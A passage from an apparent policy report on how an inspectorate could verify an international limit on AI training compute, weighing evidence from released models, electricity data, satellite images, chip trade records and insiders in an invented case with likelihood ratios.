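A missing sign can also be evidence against a route that should have produced it. The IAEA's Physical Model, a collection of documents on the technologies for producing weapons-usable material, grades its indicators accordingly. A strong indicator is both necessary for an activity (the activity cannot occur without it) and sufficient (nothing else produces it). A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak indicator is neither.

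None of the five AI indicators is strong in this sense. A large power draw is a medium indicator of an undeclared data centre with 10,000 chips. The chips cannot run without about 10 megawatts, but a cryptocurrency mine can use the same amount. If an inspectorate could account for every load of that size in a state, it could rule out such a data centre there. A released model is only a weak indicator. A developer can build a strong model lawfully, and can also keep a forbidden one private, so the absence of a release proves little.

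For an AI inspectorate, as for the IAEA, failing to find a sign means little if the search was incomplete, and the inspectorate will rarely have complete electricity records for a whole country. Renda and colleagues warn that open sources matter most for undeclared activities but may also be least reliable there, because a state can suppress evidence or plant false evidence.

### The routes in the invented case

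All five indicators in the invented case fit an undeclared data centre. Diversion of chips from a declared site fits less well, because the chips in this case are imports that the inspectorate never matched to an owner. The inspectorate can check for diversion by counting the chips at the declared sites. If none are missing, it can give diversion little weight.

A run in a declared data centre would need no new building or chips. If the run took place there, the 12-megawatt site, its cooling equipment and the unmatched imports are unrelated to it, and only the model and the insider's report are evidence of the violation. The same is true if the laboratory rented its computing power abroad.

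This limits what a visit to the suspicious building could settle. If inspectors find a cryptocurrency mine there, they can rule out the building as the site of the run, but they still have to explain the model and the insider's report. An inspectorate that had considered only undeclared data centres might then close the case, even if the run had taken place in a building already on its list.

It would be easier to start by asking the insider where the run took place. If the insider names the 12-megawatt site, the physical evidence and the insider's report concern the same place. If the insider names a declared data centre, the inspectorate should ask for that site's records of chip use, and the satellite images no longer matter much. If the insider doesn't know, all of these routes remain possible.

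In this case, building on an existing model is a benign explanation for the strong model, because a laboratory that improved a published model using a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold broke no rule.

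## Weighing evidence from a released model

Examining the model can help determine whether the laboratory in the invented case trained it from scratch or improved a published one. An inspectorate can examine a public model without asking for access to any site. Model forensics means inferring from a finished model how its developer trained it, on what data and with how much computation. Analysts can calculate the training FLOP from the model's size and training data, estimate it from the model's performance, or test whether the model was derived from another.

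The form of the release limits what outsiders can examine. Anyone can inspect the weights if the developer publishes them, but if it keeps them on its own computers and sells access online, outsiders see only the model's output and may have to guess even its size.

### Compute from size and data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting one token takes about two operations for each parameter (another name for a weight), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total for a training run is therefore roughly

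6 x parameters x training tokens.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active ones.

Meta's smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 x (7 x 10^9) x (2 x 10^12) = 8.4 x 10^22 FLOP.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take 8.4 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^25 threshold in the invented case. Training it on 24 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. The weight files from the two runs would be the same size, because training changes the weights' values but not their number. An analyst who counts the parameters exactly could therefore still misjudge the training compute by a factor of twelve.

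Researchers can recover some information about training data from a model's weights, but so far not the amount of data. The method in *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in the data, with an average error of about 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2 Small, both small models from before 2020. The method in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) searches for data that would have had the same effect as the real data, but it requires the starting weights and the number of training steps. An inspectorate would have neither, and the number of steps is close to what it wants to find out.

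The number of chips and the length of the run do not help either, because only the developer knows them for certain, and the developer could lie.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its database of models, shows how much uncertainty missing details add. Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% error range. The range is a factor of 3 either way if the developer reported the details, 10 if some were ambiguous, and 31 if Epoch AI had to rely on plausible guesses about hardware and training time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 has the widest range. For a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP, a range this wide runs from about 3 x 10^23 to 3 x 10^26, so it can't show whether a run crossed the threshold.

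### Compute from performance

When a developer discloses almost nothing, analysts can still test the model. Models that took more compute to train generally score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI therefore fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training FLOP *F*:

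*C* = *k* x ln(*F*) + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To infer *F* from *C*, an analyst needs to know *b*, which a secretive laboratory won't have published.

Small differences in capability also correspond to large differences in compute. With the study's average *k* of 0.168, a model 0.2 units more capable than another needs e^(0.2/0.168), or about 3.3, times as much compute if their algorithms are equally good. The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

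A single score can mislead too. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. A laboratory that concentrated on coding could therefore look surprisingly strong to an inspectorate that tested only coding. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved its Capabilities Index, which grew out of this work, to a statistical model with better-justified error ranges. That helps with the uncertainty in *C*, but *b* keeps rising, which is the larger problem.

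### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) gives the examples of DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, which all outperform older models that used the same amount of compute. Researchers disagree widely about the rate of this progress.

In 2024, Ho and other colleagues published the standard low estimate, that the compute needed for initial training fell about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of between about 3x and 4x. In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. But they estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, and the yearly figure was 4x with one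 family and 20x with another. Their full range is 1x to 50x.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest amount of compute that had been enough up to that time. The median rate of decline was 16x a year, and an average that gave some levels more weight was about 60x. This is the relevant kind of progress here because a laboratory that surprises an inspectorate has usually matched a capability that another developer had already reached.

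The method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is fragile. A critic who commented on the full text pointed out that the results for single capability levels ranged from about 2x to almost 30,000x. The critic also thought that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress. In September 2025, DeepSeek released a model trained with an estimated 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP. The critic still forecast that a year later someone would match its score with about 3 x 10^23 FLOP, a 13x reduction. The critic's 80% range works out at 4x to 63x, which includes the paper's 60x, so the disagreement was more about the method than the estimate.

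The table applies five of these figures to a laboratory that has matched a year-old model of 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | FLOP needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of initial training | 3x | 3.3 x 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1.7 x 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 6 x 10^23 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20x | 5 x 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.7 x 10^23 |

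All five results are below the threshold. An inspectorate could infer from performance alone that a laboratory had exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if the laboratory matched a year-old model trained with more than 3 x 10^25 FLOP at the slowest rate, or more than 6 x 10^26 at the fastest. The figure for the older model's compute may itself be an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

There is also no good reason to settle on one rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who contributed to several of the estimates, gives a best guess of 10x a year with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The rate is hard to estimate partly because an improvement may save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind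 current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they don't show how much an improvement saves near 10^25.

### Distillation

A laboratory can save much more compute by training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which learned from BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the compute. Like most such figures, the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. An inspectorate is right to leave it out too, provided that another developer trained the stronger model and the agreement covers only new runs.

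Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they calculated their 6x figure, so an analyst who uses it has to allow for a further saving from distillation. MIRI's figures for catching up probably already include some of that saving, so adding all of it to them would count part of it twice.

How much a model gains from distillation is difficult to measure from outside, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* reports that Anthropic later made a similar accusation against operators it linked to Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. These are a competitor's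 allegations, and even if the counts are right, they do not show how much the resulting models gained.

The training itself would have taken little compute. If we assume that each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through all of them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7 x 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The laboratory would still need a model to start from, but it could download one.

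Distillation can break other rules without breaking a limit on compute. Anthropic says the accounts violated its terms of service. Lawyers cited in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* say developers probably hold no copyright in their models' outputs, so their remedies lie mainly in contract. Some researchers also object to how the American companies have presented the practice, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American response to unease about China's progress. An inspectorate does not need to settle that argument. If a laboratory distilled its model and stayed below 10^25 FLOP, distillation is a benign explanation under the agreement, even if the other developer objects.

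In this dispute, Anthropic counted accounts and exchanges on its own service, so the developer of the stronger model may hold better evidence of distillation than anyone can extract from the weaker one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect distillation campaigns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). An inspectorate could ask for that information, though it would have to remember that these companies compete with the laboratories they accuse.

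### Descent from another model

A laboratory that improved a published model started from that model's weights, which leaves a trace analysts can test for. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models began from separate random weights.

The units in a layer of a neural network can be in any order without affecting what the network does, so two models that started from separate random weights would share an order only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. If they match far more often than expected by chance, the models share an ancestor. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely.

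Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 published models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, while the values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as chance predicts. An inspectorate can therefore choose its rate of false alarms. If it accepts only p-values below 0.001, it will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 1,000. The test also confirmed that a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral derived from Llama 2.

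A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that compares two sets of signals within each layer, because a developer would have to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. This test still detected the relationship after they retrained any one of a model's 32 main processing layers from scratch. But they cannot list every possible disguise, and a state would have the resources to try more of them.

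A match would make the strong model less suspicious, but it would not show how much training the laboratory added. The developers of one model in the study started from Llama 2's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens, and the test still easily linked the model to Llama 2. A state could exploit this by starting a forbidden run from published weights. Inspectors would then correctly trace the model to an apparently innocent source, even if nearly all the compute was new.

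If the test finds no match, an inspectorate can give little weight to the possibility that the laboratory started from one of the models compared. It still cannot rule out distillation, because the test counts a distilled model as independent if that model began from its own random weights.

All this requires the weights. If the laboratory offers only online access, analysts have to compare outputs, which is less reliable. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models 250 fixed prompts and compares the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next. Its main version uses signals from inside the model, but a version that needs only the top five output tokens works about as well. In a test on 32 published models, a randomly chosen related pair had a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 86% of the time.

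That is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but too weak to establish descent. Wu and colleagues also tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training other developers' published models on answers from its own R1. For each one, they ranked 33 candidates for the model it was built on. The right candidate was always in the top two, but came first only once.

Shared training data can also make one model look as if it was derived from another. Models trained on identical data but sharing no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 between models and the published versions they came from. Two laboratories that downloaded the same public text could therefore produce models that wrongly appear to be related.

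### What the model cannot reveal

Model forensics is no use if the state keeps its model private. Even published weights don't reliably show where the model was trained, and the date of training is almost as uncertain. Analysts can sometimes show that some training happened after a certain date, for example if the model's output includes details of a recent event, but a laboratory may have done most of the training before the agreement took effect and added recent data afterwards.

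### The model in the invented case

The inspectorate judges that if the state carried out an undeclared run, the probability of seeing a model this strong is 0.6. The remaining 0.4 covers runs that fail or produce an unremarkable model, and models that the state keeps to itself. If there was no such run, the inspectorate puts the probability at 0.15, to allow for better algorithms, distillation or a published starting point. The likelihood ratio is

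0.6 / 0.15 = 4.

Both probabilities are invented, and the second, 0.15, is easier to dispute. An analyst who believes that compute requirements fall 60x a year would expect more laboratories to reach this performance lawfully. If that analyst raises 0.15 to 0.3, the ratio drops from 4 to 2. Raising 0.6 as far as 0.9, with 0.15 unchanged, would only increase the ratio from 4 to 6.

If the state had released no strong model, the ratio would be 0.4 / 0.85, or about 0.47, which would roughly halve the odds of an undeclared run.

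The inspectorate could refine the ratio of 4 by asking the laboratory for the model's weights. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.15 comes from the chance that the laboratory built on a published model. If the independence test finds no ancestor, the 0.15 falls to 0.10 and the ratio rises to 0.6 / 0.10, or 6, assuming that a secret run would have started from random weights. If the test finds an ancestor that was already almost as strong, the model's performance is no longer surprising and the ratio falls towards 1. Records of heavy use of another developer's model would also lower the ratio. The inspectorate uses 4 until it has such evidence.

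## Weighing electricity data and satellite images

An inspectorate can use electricity records and satellite images to find sites that may hold AI chips and to estimate how many, because thousands of chips need a building, a lot of power and a way to get rid of heat. Both are more useful for locating training than the model itself, because nobody can tell from a model's weights where it was trained.

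### Steady power use

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night. AI chips run day and night, so a data centre's consumption stays high and nearly constant. An analyst with a utility's meter records can look for customers whose load is large and hardly changes between noon and midnight.

Besides cryptocurrency mines, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses as customers with this pattern. The 137 known American cryptocurrency mines have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts each, more than six times the load of the site in the invented case.

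The utility also has to hand over its records, which a state with something to hide can prevent. And an operator can stay off the grid by generating its own power. If it burns gas, satellites may be able to detect the nitrogen oxides it emits, as Gauld, Varon and colleagues found in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). They studied Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with roughly 770,000 AI chips, which draws power from its own gas plant just across the state line in Mississippi. They took hourly readings from TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, rotated each one to line up the wind, and averaged them over two-week periods. Then they subtracted the pollution present before the plant opened.

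A plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms expected from its permit for permanent turbines. Most of the turbines on site were temporary and lacked the equipment that removes these gases. The method would have detected nothing if the plant had emitted only the expected amount.

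A 12-megawatt site would be far too small to find this way. It would emit about 11 kilograms an hour at the rate of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour that Gauld and colleagues inferred for turbines without the cleaning equipment.

### What analysts look for in images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top. The second is a row of backup generators, which are plain boxes beside the building. The third is a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of electricity from the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

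Some data centres lack one or more of these features. Operators in China and the United Arab Emirates sometimes put substations inside buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

Resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, also affects what an analyst can recognise. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images at 10 metres, enough to notice cleared land or a new building. Analysts need about 50 centimetres to recognise the equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial suppliers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering a country of 100,000 square kilometres once would cost $1.5 million, so an inspectorate would normally buy detailed images only of places it already has some reason to examine.

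Construction is easier to see than operation. Builders clear land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and install power and cooling equipment. Each stage changes a wide area. The Federation of American Scientists reports that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. An inspectorate that notices the building work could therefore have many months' warning of a training run that lasts only 29 days. A state can avoid giving that warning by putting the chips in an existing building, which is more practical for 10,000 chips than for 100,000.

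An ordinary photograph of a finished data centre reveals little about whether it is running, because cooling towers look much the same whether their fans are turning quickly, slowly or not at all. Infrared images may be more informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using them to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run and need cooling constantly, though a factory that never stops might well look similar. SatVu launched an infrared satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing such images on data centres to future research.

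### Estimating a site's computing capacity

After identifying a data centre, Epoch AI estimates its size from the cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. An analyst identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat each unit can remove, and from this the analyst calculates

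IT power = capacity per cooling unit x number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's peak demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other operators.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists how much water the towers can handle, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by a standard industry conversion.

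Epoch AI finds that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of 2. It also adjusted its model to fit some of the sites it uses as checks, so errors at new sites may be larger. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

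Documents help catch such errors. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, based on reported power figures and its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. An inspectorate can't expect a state to publish accurate permits for a secret data centre, so its own estimates would usually be less certain.

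Converting power into computing capacity adds another uncertainty, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt.

If the 12-megawatt site in the invented case has 10 megawatts of IT power, it could hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first rate and 23,000 at the second. At the speed assumed for the 29-day run, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 34 days with the smaller number of chips and 13 days with the larger. An inspectorate that knows the site's power exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of almost three about how quickly the site can finish a forbidden run.

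### Comparing images with announcements and permits

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed this with a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before, which shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025, the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and what seems to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had first promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone.

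In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs commissioned by the project's critics provided the decisive evidence that the site had more than that, showing 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

The Colossus case is the closer parallel to checking an agreement, because the photographs showed more equipment than the permits allowed. But the permits limited turbines, which stand outdoors and can be counted from the air. Aerial photographs would not directly show a breach of a limit on FLOP, because the computation happens inside the building.

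In both cases the analysts also knew where to look. Khazna was publicising its project and may have exaggerated its progress, whereas a state with a secret site would say nothing or call it a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists itself considers such images poorly suited to finding data centres without a known location to check.

### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten assess how hard it is to find sites of four sizes. The table gives their judgement for sites that nobody has tried to hide. The power draw in the first row is scaled up from their smaller sites.

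| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Likely |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

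Sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to detect, mainly because of how they are cooled. Large cooling towers are worth their cost only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so operators of smaller sites use air-cooled chillers, which are less distinctive. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

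Electricity records become less useful too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which doesn't include ordinary businesses with a similar load.

Every row of the table becomes less favourable if a state deliberately hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. A state could put the chips underground, for example. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site's compressors and fans, but inspectors would have to place them nearby, so the sensors are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail than satellites can, but they need permission to fly over it.

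### Clymer's classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that decides from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

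They do not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts. Without it, a perfect score is hard to interpret, because a classifier that misses some sites can easily find every site in a small sample. If it misses 26% of large data centres, it still has a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above the following limits:

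| Sites tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For samples of about 30 or more, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of sites. The same reasoning applies to the four small sites, all of which the classifier missed. A classifier that finds half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6% of the time, so these misses are weak evidence that such sites are undetectable.

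These limits also assume that the test sites resemble the ones an inspectorate is looking for. Tests can only use sites already identified as data centres, which are probably easier to recognise than disguised ones. An inspectorate could therefore classify three hundred known sites correctly and still be badly wrong about hidden ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report the classifier's false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings it wrongly labels as data centres. This rate matters at least as much as the miss rate in a search of a whole country.

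### Searching thousands of buildings

Suppose an inspectorate runs a classifier over 30,000 buildings, five of which are hidden AI data centres. The classifier misses none of the five and has a false-alarm rate of only 1%. It flags all five real sites and

29,995 x 0.01 = about 300

ordinary buildings. A flagged building is therefore a hidden data centre with a probability of 5/305, or about 1.6%.

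A hidden data centre is 100 times as likely as an ordinary building to be flagged, so a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100. But the prior odds are only about 1 to 6,000, so the odds that a flagged building is a hidden data centre are still only about 1 to 60. For half of the flagged buildings to be hidden data centres, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 6,000.

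A second check can remove false alarms that a better classifier might not. If checking electricity records ruled out 95% of the false alarms and none of the real sites, 15 ordinary buildings and five data centres would remain. One in four would then be real, and an analyst could study all 20 in detail. This works only if the two checks do not fail on the same buildings. A chemical plant with large cooling towers, for example, would look like a data centre on both.

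Published tests of automatic recognition are still easier than searching satellite images for undeclared data centres. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on free satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres. The best model scored 77.6% for data centres on a measure that combines the share of real data centres it found with the share of its data-centre labels that were right. But every image was centred on a piece of infrastructure, such as an airport, a power plant or a data centre, and the models only had to identify which kind. They never had to distinguish data centres from ordinary warehouses or office blocks, so the test does not show how often they would raise false alarms in a search. The labels also came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and the researchers did not check them worldwide.

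Researchers usually start with a name or an address. Epoch AI finds most data centres through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, and then examines satellite images. Similarly, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers took addresses from commercial records and then used images to confirm that each building could reasonably be a large data centre. The paper warns that the images may be out of date.

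This approach works well for sites that someone has mentioned in public. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Epoch has prioritized large sites and acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

### Why neither sign shows training

Even an error-free search would produce only a list of AI data centres. Epoch AI notes that operators may use the same data centres to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers, and an operator can switch between these uses without changing anything a satellite could see.

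Analysts cannot settle the question by finding out who owns the site either. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI often cannot determine who uses a given data centre because the contracts are secret.

Internet traffic is not a better clue. The chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model, but they do so over the data centre's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular, and an operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the training cluster from the internet.

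Neither electricity data nor satellite images show what the chips are doing, so both are much weaker evidence of undeclared training than the search example suggests. A classifier with a likelihood ratio of 100 distinguishes hidden data centres from ordinary buildings, but the inspectorate has to distinguish a state that carried out an undeclared training run from one that did not. A state that did not may also have data centres that serve customers.

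### Electricity and images in the invented case

The inspectorate judges that if the state carried out an undeclared run, the probability of finding an unexplained steady load of about 12 megawatts is 0.6. The remaining 0.4 covers runs in declared data centres or abroad, as well as hidden sites that generate their own power. If there was no such run, it puts the probability at 0.2, to allow for a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a commercial data centre that nobody has yet identified. The likelihood ratio is

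0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

For the images, it puts the probability of finding heavy cooling equipment at an unexplained site at 0.75 if there was a run and 0.25 if there was not. The first figure is higher than the one for electricity because the inspectorate can buy images without help from the state's utilities. The second is also higher, because many industrial processes need similar equipment. The likelihood ratio is again

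0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

All four probabilities are invented, and the two ratios treat the signs separately, although a single lawful data centre could produce both.

The figures of 0.2 and 0.25 must describe the whole state, not just one building, because an inspectorate that searches a country will always find some building that looks more suspicious than the rest. Suppose the state has 100 lawful industrial sites, each with a 1% chance of looking like the one in the images. The probability that at least one does is then 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even if a secret training run were certain to produce such a site, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6. These figures therefore suit a state with few large industrial sites, or one where the inspectorate has already identified most of them.

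If the inspectorate had searched just as thoroughly and found no unexplained load, the likelihood ratio for electricity would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Finding no unexplained site with heavy cooling would give a ratio of 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. Each result would lower the odds of an undeclared run, but neither would come close to ruling one out.

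## Weighing chip trade records and whistleblower reports

An unexplained building with a large electrical load is more suspicious if AI chips have also entered the country without reaching any declared data centre. Trade records can show that chips are missing, and an insider may be able to explain where they went and what they were for.

### Counting chips by subtraction

Chip accounting starts with the number of chips manufacturers have sold and subtracts those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that leave 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips without a known owner. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

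The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies the same total of about 20 million. Inspectors who count physical chips would need to convert, because one of Google's TPUv7 chips has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s.

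Epoch AI infers chip sales mainly from manufacturers' revenue and average prices, rather than counting individual chips. It then divides the sales among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, discloses only that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI puts whatever it cannot assign to an owner in a category called "Other", which also includes any errors from the earlier steps.

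Those errors can be large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The mistake had inflated "Other" by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole estimate of unaccounted-for chips.

Most of the real chips in "Other" probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. Some chips are in transit, since manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. Even when a chip's owner is known, the accounts don't show which country the chip is in or who rents it.

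The 10,000 chips in the 29-day calculation are 0.05% of the world total, so an inspectorate could not find them by subtracting the chips it can account for from that total. It would need a register that records each chip's movement from the factory to a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. But a register started today would cover only new chips, and the inspectorate would still have to find the millions already sold.

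### Comparing two countries' customs records

If one country exports a server to another, both should record it. Comparing the two sets of figures, known as mirror statistics, can reveal goods that only one country recorded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

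This comparison probably works because smugglers have to deceive officials outside China to get round US export controls, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so the buyer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A state planning an undeclared training run would have reason to hide the chips, and because it controls its own customs service, it could leave them out of its import figures. The inspectorate would then have to look for exports that the importing state never recorded.

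Lawful trade also produces mismatches. Goods often pass through a third port, and the two countries may then record different origins or destinations. The US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally made US imports from China look larger than China's reported exports. The total difference between the two countries' records for 2018 to 2024 was only 1.3%, but CFR warns that this figure obscures a break in the pattern. A small total difference therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual records agree.

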